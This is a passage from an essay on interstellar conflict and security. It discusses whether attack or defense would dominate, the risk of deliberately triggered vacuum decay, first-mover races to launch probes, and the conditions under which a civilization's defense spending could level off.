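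Fear of attack could also start a war. The essay *Colder Wars* argues that the threat of retaliation will not keep the peace in space and that preemptive strikes are almost certain. It compares the reasoning to early Cold War proposals to attack the Soviet Union before it had many nuclear weapons. Retaliation deters only if the victim survives and knows who attacked. Scattered, moving habitats would probably survive a first strike, so the essay's argument is stronger for a civilization that still lives on a few planets.

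Scattering can also reduce output. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk noted that the most efficient large structures may be easy targets because they can't dodge. If a civilization replaces a fixed ring of solar collectors with mobile habitats that produce 30% less, the lost output is part of what it gives up for defense, although no military budget includes it.

### Destroying everything

Stone expects conflict between star systems to favor attackers, because destroying has always been easier than building. A nuclear attack could destroy within an hour a country that took thousands of years to develop. But an attacker who wants resources gains little from ruins, so this argument applies mainly to attackers who want destruction or are willing to threaten it.

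The worst case is vacuum decay. Empty space may not be in its most stable state. If it isn't, a violent enough event might push a tiny region into a more stable one, and the change would spread at about the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Stone guesses there is a 50% chance that this is physically possible. Greenblatt put the chance that anyone could cause it at about 40%, based on the views of the best-informed people he had heard from.

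Vacuum decay is not a parasite, because no one gains the use of what it destroys, and Greenblatt does not count it against defense dominance. But an actor who could credibly threaten it might demand tribute from a far richer civilization. In terms of the formula above, no amount of defense would stop the attack once it began, so all spending would have to go to prevention.

Stone argues that in a large enough civilization, someone will eventually cause such a disaster. Suppose each of 100 billion star systems independently has a one-in-a-trillion chance of doing so per century. The chance that at least one does is about 10% in the first century and 63% after ten. This assumes that each system's risk stays constant. If it halved every century, the total risk would never exceed about 18%, so prevention can start out imperfect as long as it keeps improving.

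A commenter on *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* objected that most of the disasters Stone lists either allow some defense, as hostile self-copying probes do, or depend on doubtful physics. The objection makes the list less alarming, but one real disaster with no possible defense would be enough for Stone's argument.

### The advantage of starting early

Greenblatt also worried that a race to launch probes would favor people who think less before they act. If two groups launch equally fast ships from the same place, the one that leaves a year earlier reaches everything first. A group that wanted to reflect for 1,000 years could lose almost all the unclaimed space.

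If everyone waited, they would lose almost nothing. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates that the expansion of the universe makes about one five-billionth of the reachable galaxies unreachable each year, so a shared delay of 1,000 years would lose about one five-millionth of them. Stone proposes banning interstellar travel until people have worked out how to govern a galaxy, and notes that later, faster ships could probably catch up with slow early ones.

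A shared delay in launching looks like one of the best agreements available, because everyone gives up so little and gains time to make other agreements. It would also be easiest to enforce while everyone still lives around one star. But a locust-like agent would not keep to it, so some authority would have to watch every possible launch site, which would bring all the dangers of central control.

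### Conditions for a ceiling

The list below assumes the civilization has enough resources for both its upkeep and defense at the ceiling. The more conditions on the list fail, the less reason there is to expect the ceiling to hold.

| Condition | Where it is most likely to hold | What could break it |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping an attack takes a small fraction of what the attack takes | Between distant galaxies | New weapons, or targets that can't move |
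| No attacker can gather many times the defender's resources | Where all territory has an owner | A rival that expands faster into empty space |
| Attackers want resources and not destruction | Among agents that can bargain | Hatred, or agents that enjoy fighting |
| No small group can destroy everything | Where physics rules out vacuum decay | A way to trigger it |
| Parties discover broken promises in time to respond | With large, visible weapons and short distances | Hidden software, or delays of many years |
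| Members can restrain or replace whoever enforces the rules | Where many members can act together | An enforcer stronger than all of them combined |
| Limits on growth do not leave the civilization weaker than outsiders | Where there are no outsiders | Aliens, or settlers who left before the limits |
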